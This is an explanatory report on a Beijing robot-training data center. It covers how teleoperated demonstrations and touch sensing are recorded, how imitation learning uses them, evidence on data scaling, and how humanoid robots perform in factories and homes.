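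Even modest variety multiplies the work. Four kinds of fruit, nine positions on the table, three kinds of lighting and three arrangements of clutter give 324 combinations. Shi Xuanyu, a phase-two trainer, told Huanqiu about placing a wok on a gas stove 1,250 times. The same number of attempts at the fruit task would cover each combination fewer than four times on average. A model doesn't need to see every combination, because it can learn about lighting from one fruit and about position from another. But 1,250 attempts with one apple in one spot would be much less useful for training than 1,250 varied ones, even though both would count the same toward the center's output.

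The Beijing list calls for consistent movements in varied surroundings. If half the trainers pick up an apple from above and half from the side, a model may blend the two movements and do neither well.

Sometimes the robot drops the object. Wang Qiang, technical director of Leju's training center, told Hou that recordings of failures were vital because robots had to learn what was wrong as well as what was right. Robots can learn this from a recording only if its label marks the failure. In imitation learning, a model reproduces the recorded movements, so it could otherwise learn to drop the object. Labeled failures can train software to recognize when a task has gone wrong. If the trainer picks the object up and carries on, the recording also shows how to recover from a mistake, which a robot will need to do at work and can't learn from a perfect demonstration.

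Many researchers still discard failed attempts. In a November 2026 experiment with touch sensors, Yang, Tangri and colleagues recorded 1,396 demonstrations and trained only on the 1,258 that succeeded (*Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras*, 2026). It is unclear whether the Shijingshan center includes failed attempts in its published output.

### What touch adds

Tashan, the operator of phase three, makes capacitive touch sensors, which detect contact that cameras miss. In a simple version, two conductors sit on either side of a soft layer. Pressing the layer brings them closer together, which changes the electrical signal. Compressing the layer by one-tenth raises the capacitance by about 11 percent. The electric field also extends slightly beyond the surface, so the sensor can detect an object just before contact. *AI触觉传感器* (2025), a Tashan Technology product brochure,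 lists a resolution of 0.01 newtons, about the weight of one gram, and claims that the sensors can distinguish more than 30 materials. The specifications come from the company's own laboratory.

Tashan's sensors can measure force in three directions, one straight into the surface and two along it. The sideways forces are the first sign that an object is slipping. A 60-gram egg weighs about 0.6 newtons. If two fingers hold it from the sides and the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each has to press with at least 0.6 newtons to hold it up. A wet shell has less friction and needs a firmer grip, but too firm a grip will crack it. A camera has trouble telling these cases apart, but a touch sensor can register the sideways load and the first small slip while there is still time to tighten the grip.

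The trainer also has to judge the robot's grip pressure by eye, because ordinary hand controllers don't convey it. The equipment for Leju's touch release includes a glove that pushes back on the wearer's fingers as the robot grips. A trainer who can feel the egg will probably record a gentler, more consistent grip. The touch readings in the file are useful to a model whether or not the trainer felt anything.

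Wu Hongxiao, the phase-three engineer, told Sputnik that one example is plugging in and removing a USB connector. *TacGooseBumps* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) explains why this is hard to do by sight. The view from the wrist hardly changes as the plug touches the casing, enters the socket and reaches the end, but the robot has to search sideways at the first stage, push forward at the second, and stop and let go at the third. The forces do change. The casing takes some of the plug's weight, the weight returns to the gripper when the plug enters the socket, and the end of the socket pushes back.

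Their robot succeeded in 60 percent of attempts with cameras alone and in 75 percent with an ordinary pressure sensor. Covering the sensor with small rubber domes raised success to 90 or 95 percent, depending on the type of dome. The domes tilt under sideways force, which makes that force visible in the pressure readings. In a test with raw eggs, the robot also put the eggs down more gently with the domes. Each version had only 20 attempts, so the increase from 60 to 75 percent could easily be luck. The gain from the domes is more convincing because two different designs produced it.

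*UniVTAC* (2026) reports that a robot without touch sensing often pushed a misaligned USB plug too hard and jammed it, while a version with touch sensing adjusted the plug after the first contact. In a related test with a tube, neither version could recover when the starting position was far off.

Yang and colleagues, at Toyota Research Institute, ran the best test of when touch is worth recording. They put two inexpensive touch pads on a robot arm and collected about 200 successful demonstrations for each group of tasks. They then trained versions of the same model on the same demonstrations, some with the touch readings and some without. For three tasks, they also compared versions with and without the wrist-camera images. Every version used images from a camera overlooking the scene and another with a first-person view. The full study ran 1,000 trials, and each figure below comes from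 60 of them.

| Task | Neither | Wrist camera | Touch | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a marker out of an opaque bag | 21.7% | 50.0% | 81.7% | 71.7% |
| Inserting a plug | 15.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 21.7% | 46.7% | 71.7% | 65.0% |

Touch helped most where the robot couldn't see, which is consistent with phase three's approach. When the robot placed a rigid block in a box, 60 percent of attempts succeeded with or without touch. Touch alone also did better than the wrist camera alone on all three tasks in the table, though the difference for the plug was too small to rule out chance. The study used one type of arm, one sensor and one training run per version, so the exact percentages may not carry over to Tashan's equipment.

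For the center, this means touch data should be worth a premium for tasks with plugs, eggs and hidden objects, but probably not for apples on an open table. Even with touch, the plug went in only about half the time. Other set-ups have done much better. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) reports that a robot using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra inserted a tube into a hole in 99 percent of attempts with touch and 31 percent without it.

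People may not have to record all this data. In *ContactDP*, Xing, Yao and colleagues (2026) taught a robot to join three types of industrial connector, using 100 program-generated demonstrations for each type. They told the program where the socket was, started the robot slightly off target and let it correct itself while the sensors recorded. This works for a connector fixed in a known place, but it would be much harder with tofu, which changes shape when the robot touches it.

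Tashan saves some human effort by starting in simulation. Training on real robots then takes about a week, according to the China Daily article that BCCCI reposted. Simulation can rule out a bad grip or an impossible reach with little effort. It models friction and the deformation of soft objects less well, so the human recordings matter most for the final moments of contact.

Tashan is also investing in a method that needs no demonstrations. It signed an agreement with Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner known for work on reinforcement learning, to build a "kindergarten" in Shougang Park where robots learn by trying things and observing the results. Beijing Daily's *A Kindergarten for Robots to Debut in Shijingshan* (2026) reported the plan in June. If the method works, Tashan will need fewer people to guide robots through tasks, but the robots will still need touch sensors to detect the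 results of their actions.

### What 6 million entries amount to

At phase two's rate of one entry every two minutes, each robot would produce 240 entries a day, or 60,000 a year. This assumes that all 100 robots work eight hours a day, 250 days a year, with no time lost to breakdowns, breaks or rebuilding the cells.

The pace is possible for short tasks. If an entry lasts 42 seconds, like the average recording in Leju's factory dataset, the trainers have 78 seconds to put the fruit back, change the scene and start again. Huanqiu reported that Shi and Han needed seven or eight days to teach a robot one scene. If Shi's 1,250 attempts with the wok took that long, the pair managed roughly 155 to 180 a day, a quarter to a third below the required rate. The wok may not have taken up all of those days, in which case the true rate was higher.

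Staffing is a bigger problem for the 6 million figure in the center's first months. Huanqiu reported 110 employees in December 2025 and two trainers for each robot. Even if all the employees were trainers, they could have run only 55 robots for a full shift, and to reach it each robot would have needed to produce an entry every 66 seconds. By March 2026, Hou reported nearly 200 trainers, enough for two at each of 100 robots. The figure is therefore more believable as a rate for 2026 than as the rate when phase two opened.

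The number of entries is a poor guide to the number of hours, because a single record takes from seconds to minutes, according to Hou. Six million entries would take about 70,000 hours at 42 seconds each and less than 12,000 at 7 seconds. They can't average three minutes, because that would take 300,000 hours and 100 robots work only 200,000 hours a year on this schedule.

The center may also count steps instead of whole demonstrations. Moving three pieces of fruit involves three picks and three places, so one recording could count as one entry or six. Counting steps would help explain why the center's stated output is so high. At phase two's stated rate, its robots would match all 58,780 recordings in Leju's factory dataset in about two and a half days. If its entries really lasted 42 seconds, one year of output would equal about 14 percent of the roughly 500,000 hours of high-quality physical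 interaction data that Datayuan says existed worldwide in early 2026. Neither comparison disproves the stated output, since centers keep most of what they sell private, but both make it more likely that many entries are short.

Zhu used another unit in July 2026, telling Global Times that the center had carried out about 15,000 "training exercises" involving atomic skills. Phase two alone should have produced around 5 million entries by then, so an exercise is probably a batch of recordings. To compare this center with another, a client would need the number of usable hours, the length of a typical entry and the variety of scenes, but the annual total doesn't provide any of these.

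## How the recordings train a robot, and how trained robots perform at work

### Copying recorded movements

Developers who buy demonstrations usually start with imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce the recorded movements. No robot has to move at this stage. Software gives the model the camera images, joint positions and instruction from one moment in a recording, and the model predicts the trainer's next command. The software compares this prediction with the recorded command, then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the difference. It repeats this many times with moments from all the demonstrations.

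In the simplest version, the aim is to make this number as small as possible:

L(θ) = (1/M) Σᵢ Σₜ ‖π(oᵢₜ, gᵢ; θ) − aᵢₜ‖²

Here i is the demonstration number and t is the time step within it. The observation oᵢₜ is what the cameras and sensors recorded at that step, gᵢ is the written instruction, and aᵢₜ is the action the trainer commanded. The model, π, turns an observation and an instruction into a predicted action. Its adjustable numbers are θ, and large models have billions of them. The double bars denote the distance between the predicted and recorded actions, which for a Kuavo robot are lists of 16 numbers, one for each arm joint and gripper. M is the number of steps in all the demonstrations, so L is the average squared error.

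Suppose the only observation is the distance to an apple, and the only action is how far to move the gripper next. In one demonstration the gripper is 10 centimeters away and the trainer moves it 2 centimeters. In another it is 20 centimeters away and the trainer moves it 5. The model multiplies the distance by a single number, w. If w is 0.2, it predicts moves of 2 and 4 centimeters. The errors are 0 and 1, and L is 0.5. If w is 0.3, both predictions are 1 centimeter too long and L is 1. The best value is 0.24, which gives moves of 2.4 and 4.8 centimeters and an L of 0.1.

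At 15 centimeters, a distance nobody recorded, the trained model would move 3.6, which is a sensible guess. But neither demonstration shows what to do if the apple rolls away. L can be low despite this gap, because it only measures errors on recorded moments.

A model trained to minimize squared error may also blend different trainers' ways of doing a task. If half the trainers steer 5 centimeters to the left of a cup and half steer 5 centimeters to the right, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is straight ahead, into the cup. Many newer models avoid this by learning the whole range of recorded movements. They use methods called diffusion and flow matching, which start from random numbers and refine them in several steps into one plausible movement, either left or right.

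### Why small errors grow

A model that predicts nearly every recorded action correctly can still fail at the job, because on a real robot each action changes the next camera image. If the gripper drifts a centimeter off course, the next image may be unlike anything in the demonstrations, so the next prediction is likely to be worse and the gripper drifts farther.

An average recording in Leju's factory dataset has about 420 steps, or 42 seconds at 10 steps a second. If the model had a 0.1 percent chance of making a mistake at each step and always recovered immediately, an attempt of that length would contain less than half a bad step on average. If every mistake left the robot lost for the rest of the job, the average would be about 77 bad steps, and doubling the job's length would raise it to about 272. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that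 in the worst case the number of bad steps grows with the square of the job's length. This is why recordings of a trainer recovering from a mistake are so valuable.

Developers also have the model predict a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, instead of one action at a time. A 420-step job needs 21 predictions if each covers 20 steps, so the model has fewer chances to start drifting. Chunks also help with pauses, when a single image doesn't show whether the trainer was about to move. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, tested different chunk lengths on simulated two-armed tasks. Average success rose from 1 percent with single actions to 44 percent with chunks of 100 actions, about two seconds of movement, and fell slightly with longer chunks.

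It fell because a robot partway through a chunk doesn't react to new images. If the apple rolls away after the chunk begins, the gripper closes on nothing. Many systems therefore carry out only the first part of each chunk before predicting again.

### From broad training to one job

A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a model already trained on images and text from the internet, which can tell an apple from an orange and match the word "box" to the right part of a picture. In the next stage, called pretraining, they train it on recordings of many tasks, often from many robots, so that it learns how images and instructions relate to movement. In the final stage, called fine-tuning or post-training, they train it on demonstrations of the job a customer wants, made with the customer's type of robot.

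Google DeepMind's *RT-2* (2023), which was trained first on internet data, succeeded in 62 percent of trials in unfamiliar situations, compared with 32 percent for an earlier model trained without that data. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, pretrained its model *π0* (2024) on about 10,000 hours of recordings from seven types of robot performing 68 tasks. Tuning it took about 5 hours of recordings for the simplest new jobs and 100 hours or more for the hardest.

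At 42 seconds per recording, 5 hours is about 430 demonstrations and 100 hours is about 8,600, close to the industry's estimates of hundreds to tens of thousands per task. This range also suggests two different products for the Shijingshan center to make: huge, varied collections for pretraining, which many developers can share, and smaller sets for tuning, each of which needs to closely match one customer's robot and job.

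Developers are trying to make the second product even smaller. *人形机器人进入生产力验证期，离ChatGPT时刻还有多远？* (刘, 2026), a report from the World Robot Conference in August, cites Gao Jiyang, founder of the Beijing robot maker Galaxea (星海图), as saying that a new multi-step task needs about 10 hours of post-training. Gao hopes to cut this to one hour in 2027, or even to a few demonstrations. It isn't clear whether the 10 hours refers to recordings or computing time. If Gao succeeds, buyers will need far fewer recordings for each job, though the model will still need its broad pretraining.

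Imitation also limits how well a robot can perform, since a model that copies a cautious trainer will be cautious too. Reinforcement learning can raise that limit. The robot attempts the task, software or a person scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to good scores more likely. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence reported that adding such practice, together with corrections from people, more than doubled the number of jobs its robots finished per hour on some of its hardest tasks. According to Beijing Daily, the reopened phase one also uses reinforcement learning for robots' further training.

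### When more data helps

A bigger dataset usually has more demonstrations, more objects and more rooms. Lin and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of each separately in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*. They recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers and trained models on different subsets. They then tested the models in more than 15,000 trials on real robots, in rooms and with objects that weren't in the training data.

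Performance depended most on how many different rooms and objects the demonstrations covered. It roughly followed a power law, with each doubling of variety removing about the same fraction of the remaining error. Extra demonstrations with the same object in the same room soon stopped helping, and about 50 for each pairing were enough. Using this rule, four people spent one afternoon collecting data for two new tasks, folding towels and unplugging a charger. Robots trained on that data succeeded about 90 percent of the time in new rooms.

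Fifty demonstrations in each of 32 rooms make 1,600, not many more than the 1,250 times Shi Xuanyu placed a wok on a stove in phase two. If Shi worked in a single mock kitchen, the result by Lin and colleagues suggests that most of those attempts did little to help the robot work in another kitchen. They may still have been useful for a customer that wanted a robot to use one stove in one place very reliably. The study covered short tasks and a fairly small model, so the threshold of 50 may not apply to a long job or to a walking robot.

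Physical Intelligence tested the same idea on longer chores in *π0.5* (2025). Its wheeled, two-armed robots cleaned kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in the training data. The company trained versions of the model on recordings from 3 to 104 locations, and performance improved as the number grew. With about 100 locations, the model did nearly as well as one trained on recordings from the test homes. The wheeled robots supplied only about 400 hours of recordings. For household work, recordings from 100 different homes may be more useful than thousands of hours from a few mock rooms, but a training center can't easily provide that many homes.

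Those 400 hours were not enough by themselves. In the first stage of training, 97.6 percent of the examples came from other sources, including other robots, laboratory recordings and the internet. When the company removed the data from other robots, performance clearly fell. This is good evidence that recordings from one type of robot can help train another, despite the embodiment gap.

Earlier evidence was similar but more mixed. The *Open X-Embodiment* project (2023) pooled recordings from 22 types of robot. A model trained on the pool succeeded about 50 percent more often on average than the existing methods of laboratories with small datasets. The same model gave no such benefit to laboratories that already had a lot of data, and only a much larger model could make use of the extra variety. A buyer with few recordings therefore has the most to gain from a center's shared data. These results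 favor phase three, which has robots of many makes, over the single-brand collections of the earlier phases.

Two later projects tested much larger amounts of data. Generalist AI's *GEN-0* (2025) used 270,000 hours of recorded manual tasks. The company found that prediction error on new tasks fell along a power law as the hours of pretraining data grew, provided the model was large enough; the smallest models stopped learning from new data. Because this result concerns prediction error (L in the formula), it is weaker evidence of how well robots finish jobs than the trials in real homes.

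Robbyant's *LingBot-VLA* (2026) measured how often robots completed whole tasks. The company pretrained its model on increasing amounts of data, from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, recorded on nine types of two-armed robot, and the success rate was still rising at 20,000 hours. It then tuned the model with 130 demonstrations for each of 100 tasks on three types of robot. The best version completed about 17 percent of its attempts, compared with about 13 percent for π0.5. A 17 percent success rate is far too low for a workplace, but the tasks were harder and more varied than most factory jobs, and 130 demonstrations is at the low end of what developers use.

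These results make it hard to say how many hours the industry needs. Zhang cites an estimate by GF Securities, a Chinese brokerage, that useful models will require at least 10 million hours and that less than 5 percent of that, or under 500,000 hours, exists worldwide. Going from 500,000 hours to 10 million takes a little over four doublings. Over that span, a robot that started out failing 10 percent of the time would end up failing about 4 percent of the time if each doubling cut failures by 20 percent, and about 1 percent of the time if each cut them by 40 percent. Nobody has published a reliable figure for how much each doubling cuts failures in the jobs that Shijingshan's customers want done, and the figure also depends on how varied the new hours are.

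The estimates of existing data are unreliable too. Zhang cites one industry estimate of 500,000 hours for China, but Datayuan gave the same number for the whole world. Generalist alone had more than half that in 2025, so these totals probably leave out private collections or use a narrow definition of good data.

### RoboMIND and the problem of quality

The Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics runs a training base elsewhere in the city and has published more about its data than the Shijingshan center has. Its free dataset, RoboMIND, first appeared in December 2024 with 107,000 demonstrations of 479 tasks on four types of robot, plus 5,000 failed attempts labeled with their causes. The version released a year later is about three times as large. Its 20 million downloads are a poor measure of use, because there are far fewer robot developers than that and the count must include many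 repeat or partial downloads.

The base covers nearly 6,000 square meters and has more than 150 robots in about 40 configurations. China Youth Daily's *具身智能训练场 机器人“上课”忙* (2026), an account of a visit in October, gives its capacity as 180,000 hours of data a year. If the robots recorded all of it, each would need to record about 1,200 hours a year, or nearly five hours every working day. That is high but possible, and the base also has over 100 recording kits that people use without a robot. The base had delivered nearly 30,000 hours of data to outside customers, equal to about two months at full capacity.

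Shi Mingwei, who is responsible for the base's products, told China Youth Daily that 10,000 hours of high-quality data might matter more than a million hours of repetitive data. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the claim agrees with the experiments by Lin and colleagues. The base randomly changes the shape, color, number and position of objects during recording. Liu Lei, its project manager, said that the only way to tell whether data are good is to train a model on them and look at the results.

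This makes it hard for customers to judge the quality of a batch when they buy it. Zhang reports that more than 95 percent of the base's data pass inspection, but an inspector can only check for faults such as missing frames or a wrong label. A recording with no faults may still repeat a demonstration the model has already learned. Xinhua reported that an industry standard for the quality of embodied AI datasets, drafted by more than 40 organizations, was due to take effect on 1 November 2026. The standard could make inspections more consistent, though buyers can't use it to work out how much a batch will improve a particular model.

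The base tracks the model after delivery. When a robot fails at work, software reports the problem to the base, where staff analyze it and record new demonstrations of that situation. Liu gave the example of parcel sorting, which robots already do commercially. The base still records the task because soft packages, fresh vegetables and oddly shaped parcels keep causing trouble. This process requires access to failures in real workplaces, which mock rooms can't supply.

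### How many robots are working

Domestic shipments of humanoid robots totaled 23,000 in the first half of 2026. Zhu Kai said in Xinhua's *China's robots advance from stage to shop floor* (2026) that fewer than 5 percent of them were working stably on production lines, which implies fewer than 1,150 nationwide.

Another widely quoted figure for the same six months is more than 40,000. It comes from a report by the China Humanoid Robotics and Embodied Intelligence Committee of 100, an industry body, released at the World Robot Conference. Several other organizations also counted shipments.

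| Organization or person | What the count covers | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | World | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | World | More than 22,000 |
| IDC | World | Nearly 25,000 |
| IDC | China | More than 19,000 |
| Zhu Kai | China, domestic shipments | 23,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | Chinese makers | More than 30,000 |
| Committee of 100 | China | More than 40,000 |

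The IDC figures are from TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026). The figures from Smart Analytics, Counterpoint and the alliance are in ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026).

Exports seem unlikely to explain the difference between Zhu's figure of 23,000 and the committee's 40,000. If Zhu counted only robots that stayed in China and the committee counted everything Chinese companies shipped, about 17,000 robots would have had to go abroad in six months. IDC, Counterpoint and Smart Analytics each counted no more than 25,000 robots worldwide.

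Individual companies' shipments also suggest that the committee's total is too high. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) reports that AgiBot, the market leader, shipped about 8,400 robots and Unitree about 5,900. For the committee's total to be right, China's other makers would have had to ship more than 25,000. In the count TechNode reported, all other makers worldwide shipped only about 4,800.

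The committee may have used a broader definition of a humanoid robot, for example by including more wheeled or small machines. China Economic Net's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026) notes that the committee's report did not disclose how it counted. Without that information, nobody can reconcile the two figures. Zhu's figure is closer to the market researchers' counts, but Zhu didn't name a source for it.

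Zhu's 5 percent is not a failure rate, because robots delivered in June had little time to settle into a factory before he first gave the figure in July, and many buyers never intended to put them on a production line. In the count TechNode reported, industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70 percent of shipments, or over 13,000 robots, but commercial uses can include greeting visitors and serving drinks. China Economic Net reports that the manufacturer UBTECH has orders from embodied AI data centers, so some shipped robots go to places like the Shijingshan center to make training data. The figure also depends on the meaning of "stably", which could be anything from a week without a breakdown to a year without one.

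Even so, the figure is more informative than shipments alone. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) reports the committee's conclusion that the industry has moved beyond small trials into routine deployment, which the committee bases on the 40,000 shipments. Shipments can't support that conclusion, because a robot is counted whether it is working on an assembly line or sitting in a storeroom. At the same conference, several exhibitors told China Economic Net that they were working with manufacturers on trials. A shipped robot may not even be a completed sale. Unitree shipped 5,511 humanoid robots in 2025 but booked only 5,215 as sold, partly because some customers had not yet accepted theirs.

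### Robots trained on Shijingshan data

No one has published a success rate, working speed or count of human interventions for any robot trained on the Shijingshan center's data and deployed in a workplace. Zhu told Xinhua that much of the training data behind the exhibits at September's services fair came from the center. If so, developers are using the data, but the exhibits were demonstrations, and Zhu didn't say which ones used it.

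Dong Jianqiang described a week of training on real robots for phase three, but that schedule doesn't show how well the robots perform at work. According to Beijing Review's *Showcase + Scale* (2026), Zhu also said that each robot completes more than 1,000 training interactions a day. This figure measures activity at the center, and a robot can repeat an action 1,000 times without the resulting model getting any better at a customer's job.

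The most promising company based in Shijingshan is Anyverse Dynamics, which makes robots with a humanlike upper body. Beijing Review put its worldwide orders at 700 million yuan (about 103 million US dollars). Xinhua reported that 500 million yuan of business came from Envision, a green-technology group, and that in September 2026 the first K15 robots reached Envision's battery factory in France, where they are to load and unload materials.

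The two accounts differ on the timing. In August, a month before the first batch that Xinhua reported, Beijing Review reported the company's statement that its robots had already reached battery plants in France. The earlier machines may have been trial units, or the company may have been describing deliveries it expected soon. Either way, a large order and a first delivery are good evidence that customers want the robots, but only weak evidence that the robots work well. Neither article connects these robots to data from the Shijingshan center, so any success Anyverse has would not necessarily be due to the center.

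### Demonstrations, orders and shifts

Evidence from other companies is more detailed, though most of it also comes from the companies themselves. According to Liu, a Galaxea robot at the August conference picked, placed and packed more than 100 orders in a day without human intervention. If the robot worked for eight hours, that would be about one order every five minutes. The demonstration shows that the robot can keep working for a day at an exhibition booth, but the company chose the goods and arranged the shelves. Galaxea has also built an automated warehouse with the retailer JD.com, where robots perform the same steps.

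Galaxea reported orders for more than 1,000 robots to do productive work and was delivering them during 2026. Gao said the robots worked at about 70 to 80 percent of a person's speed. At 75 percent, a robot needs 10 hours and 40 minutes to do what a person does in eight hours. It could still be profitable if it works two shifts and rarely needs help. Gao also said that robots could place things fairly reliably to within centimeters but needed reinforcement learning to be accurate to within millimeters.

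Robots that succeed at a booth often do worse elsewhere. Wang Xingxing, founder of Unitree, told the conference that many models succeed nearly 100 percent of the time in a fixed setting after enough recording and training, but that the rate can drop sharply when an object or the surroundings change slightly. Unitree has worked with car factories since 2024 but has held back from a wider launch because its robots are slower than people and usually need retraining for each new task. Wang sells more humanoid robots than almost anyone, so his admission is more credible than a rival's criticism would be.

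Retraining also raises the price. A software engineer at a machine-tool factory told NoNoise, for *到底有多少人形机器人真正在干活？* (2026), that a complete package of data collection, model training, software and the robot would cost 2 to 3 million yuan, about 300,000 to 450,000 US dollars. The engineer expected very little output for the money and thought the robots were still far less efficient than people. This is one engineer's judgment of one supplier's offer, but the industry needs customers like this factory.

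Galbot's robots staff convenience pods at the Summer Palace and elsewhere, which go beyond a demonstration because they serve the public. Xinhua reported that each pod was expected to draw more than 1,000 visitors a day, or one every 36 seconds if it opens for 10 hours. The article doesn't report how many people the pods actually served, how often the robots dropped something or how often staff had to step in. The setting should help the robots, since the company decides what is on the shelves and where. A month's record of failures from the first pod would therefore be better evidence of how well the robots work than the opening of more pods.

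Xiaomi, the phone and car maker, has released some of the most specific figures on how robots perform in a factory. Its robots began work at its car plant in March 2026. Four months later, founder Lei Jun announced that their success rate at placing self-tapping nuts had risen from 90.2 to 98 percent, according to ifeng Tech's *雷军谈小米机器人汽车工厂“实习”* (2026). Xiaomi put this 1 percentage point below the rate for human workers, which means the robots failed about twice as often.

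The robots reached a 90 percent success rate on two newer jobs, folding empty parts bins and placing side panels for the car's center console into a rack. The panels are soft, long and irregular. At that rate, a robot attempting one panel a minute would fail 48 times in an eight-hour shift, so much depends on whether it can fix its own mistakes. *小米机器人亮出4个月“实习成绩单”* (辛, 2026), an enthusiastic account of the same announcement, reports that when a panel doesn't go in, the robot senses the resistance, adjusts its position and tries again. Xiaomi supported this claim with an unbroken 15-minute video.

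By November, two of the robots had worked a full eight-hour shift on the panels, stopping only to charge, a real advance on 15 minutes. QbitAI's *人形机器人开始拼真活，光跑跳翻跟头的路子走不远了* (2026) reports that panels jammed and suction cups slipped, but the robots pulled the parts out and reinserted them, and the safety worker standing by never had to intervene. The weakness of imitation learning is that errors build up, but these robots recovered from theirs. However, this was a single shift in a factory owned by the robots' maker, which would naturally publicize its best one.

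The American company Figure has reported a longer run at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where its robots loaded metal parts for welding. In November 2025, Figure said they had loaded more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours of operation, or about one every 50 seconds. Its targets were more than 99 percent correct placements and no human interventions in a shift, but average results may have differed. The job hardly varied, which fits Wang's point about fixed settings. This is still the clearest of these cases of sustained work, because it lasted for months and the customer needed the parts.

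Repeat orders would be the next useful evidence. At the August conference, industry organizer 梦雯 said in 财联社's *出货已超4万台，工厂准备好为“人形”买单了吗？* (2026) that the market had begun to look at long-term stability, repeat purchases by industrial customers, and return on investment. NoNoise suggests that a customer buying 100 robots one year and 500 the next would be a sign that the business works. Such a customer, unlike a visitor to a trade fair, would have seen the breakdowns and repair bills from the first 100.

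### Homes

Dong expects robots to take much longer to make meaningful progress in homes than in factories, and estimated "perhaps five to 10 years" for homes in the China Daily article that BCCCI reposted. Counting from March 2026, when phase three opened, that means 2031 to 2036. Dong explained that factories have standard parts and predictable conditions, while a home has the complexity of the real world in a small space.

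The research on varied settings supports this reasoning. A factory robot can learn one workstation from a few thousand demonstrations and keep working there, but a household robot has to work in kitchens where no one has recorded demonstrations. The π0.5 trials suggest that this is already possible for some chores. Xiaomi has also tried its newer model, Xiaomi-Robotics-1, in an apartment building for its employees. QbitAI reports that a robot there completed more than 50 tasks in three shared rooms, sweeping floors, clearing used tissues and cups, and straightening cushions, then looked around for anything it had missed. Shared rooms in a company building are tidier and more alike than family homes, but the trial suggests that robots may be ready for simple cleaning before the later end of Dong's range.

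Galbot founder Wang He expects robots to succeed at 70 to 80 percent of a broad range of everyday tasks by 2028. Unitree founder Wang Xingxing set a similar standard of completing about 80 percent of tasks in an unfamiliar place from spoken or written instructions alone. In August 2026 he thought this was two to three years away at best and five to ten at worst. A year earlier he had estimated one to five years. Dong's estimate falls at the slow end of the 2026 range. A household robot that met either founder's standard would still fail at about 20 to 30 percent of tasks, which might be acceptable for picking up cushions but not for carrying hot soup.

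## Recording people instead of robots, and robots at real work sites

### Why RealMan calls mock-room data "too clean"

When RealMan left phase one, it told Southern Metropolis Daily that trained robots struggle in unfamiliar places because recordings from laboratory teleoperation come from surroundings that are "too clean". The lighting is fixed, the scenes are few and little goes wrong. A model trained on these recordings handles glare, misshapen parts and uneven floors badly because the recordings include none of them.

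A later experiment supports the point about lighting. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) taught a two-armed robot four tasks, including folding a towel and putting things in a drawer, using 50 demonstrations of each. The robot succeeded in 57.5 percent of attempts in the setting where they had recorded the demonstrations, but in only one of 40 attempts when they changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both.

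That is a strong case against recording everything in one unchanging scene, but a mock room can be changed. Trainers in phase two already vary the lighting and rearrange the objects, though they can't stage surprises that nobody has thought of.

RealMan also considers each usable hour recorded in a mock room too expensive, because the site, equipment and full-time team are purely development spending. For example, if an hour of recording costs 100 yuan and only a quarter of it is usable, each usable hour costs 400 yuan. At a real work site, a customer pays for the job and the recording is a by-product, so the fee covers some of the cost. RealMan gave no figures for either method, and it sells the robots and remote-control network needed to record at real work sites.

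RealMan's own totals suggest that usable hours were scarce. 紫牛新闻's *聚焦WAIC｜风向改变！具身智能新标准* (2026) put the real-robot data from RealMan's Beijing and Changzhou centers at more than 10,000 hours in July. If the 108 robots in phase one alone had worked eight hours a day, 250 days a year, they would have run for nearly 290,000 hours by then. Some surely stood idle, and the total may include only recordings that RealMan kept, but a yield of around 3.5 percent would make any data expensive. Dividing 10,000 hours among the roughly ten million segments that RealMan reported for Beijing gives less than four seconds per segment, so the segments must be single steps, such as one grasp, rather than whole jobs.

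RealMan acknowledged to Southern Metropolis Daily that staged laboratory recordings had filled an early gap, when developers had no real-robot data to train on, and had supported the first models of basic movements. People in the industry told Yicai that data centers still have value while the field is young.

The better reason to keep training centers is that staff can repeat a task under controlled conditions. To find out whether glare makes a robot miss a cup, they can leave the cup in place and move only the lamp. They can also make a box slip 50 times in a morning. A warehouse might take months to produce that many slips, and its owner would try to prevent them.

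### Robots that record while they work

RealMan's alternative is its Global Labor Network (GLN), through which a person in one city operates a robot in another. According to Wallstreetcn's *具身智能抢数据，睿尔曼把机器人送进真实场景* (2026), the operator decides on the next move, the robot carries it out, and the cameras, joints and gripper record it together. The resulting training data pairs images with movements, much like data from a mock room, but it comes from work that somebody needed done.

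ifeng Tech's *睿尔曼智能WRC 2026启动GLN真实场景部署计划，机械臂获CR L3认证* (2026) reports that operators in Beijing used the network during the World Robot Conference in August to set up equipment and inspect a production line in Changzhou. RealMan owns the factory, so this was a real workplace but not an outside customer's. The company has also tried its robots in a restaurant kitchen in Yining, in China's far west, where they pulled noodles, chopped vegetables and grilled kebabs. ifeng Tech's *睿尔曼智能发布两款RealBOT机器人* (2026) reported that trial on 19 July. It also described a demonstration in which someone at the Beijing training center controlled a robot making tea in Shanghai, so RealMan was already using the center to control a robot elsewhere nine days before Sputnik's report.

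RealMan's plans are much larger than its results so far. China.com reports a goal of more than 1,000 kinds of real task for Changzhou. The company also planned to put robots into nearly 1,000 real settings during 2026, but only 30-odd were at work in late August.

Distance causes some delay, which RealMan puts in the range of milliseconds. A signal takes about 10 milliseconds to travel through optical fiber from Beijing to Changzhou and back, and the cameras, video compression and motors add more. The delay hardly matters for opening a refrigerator, but it could matter a lot for catching a part that has started to slip.

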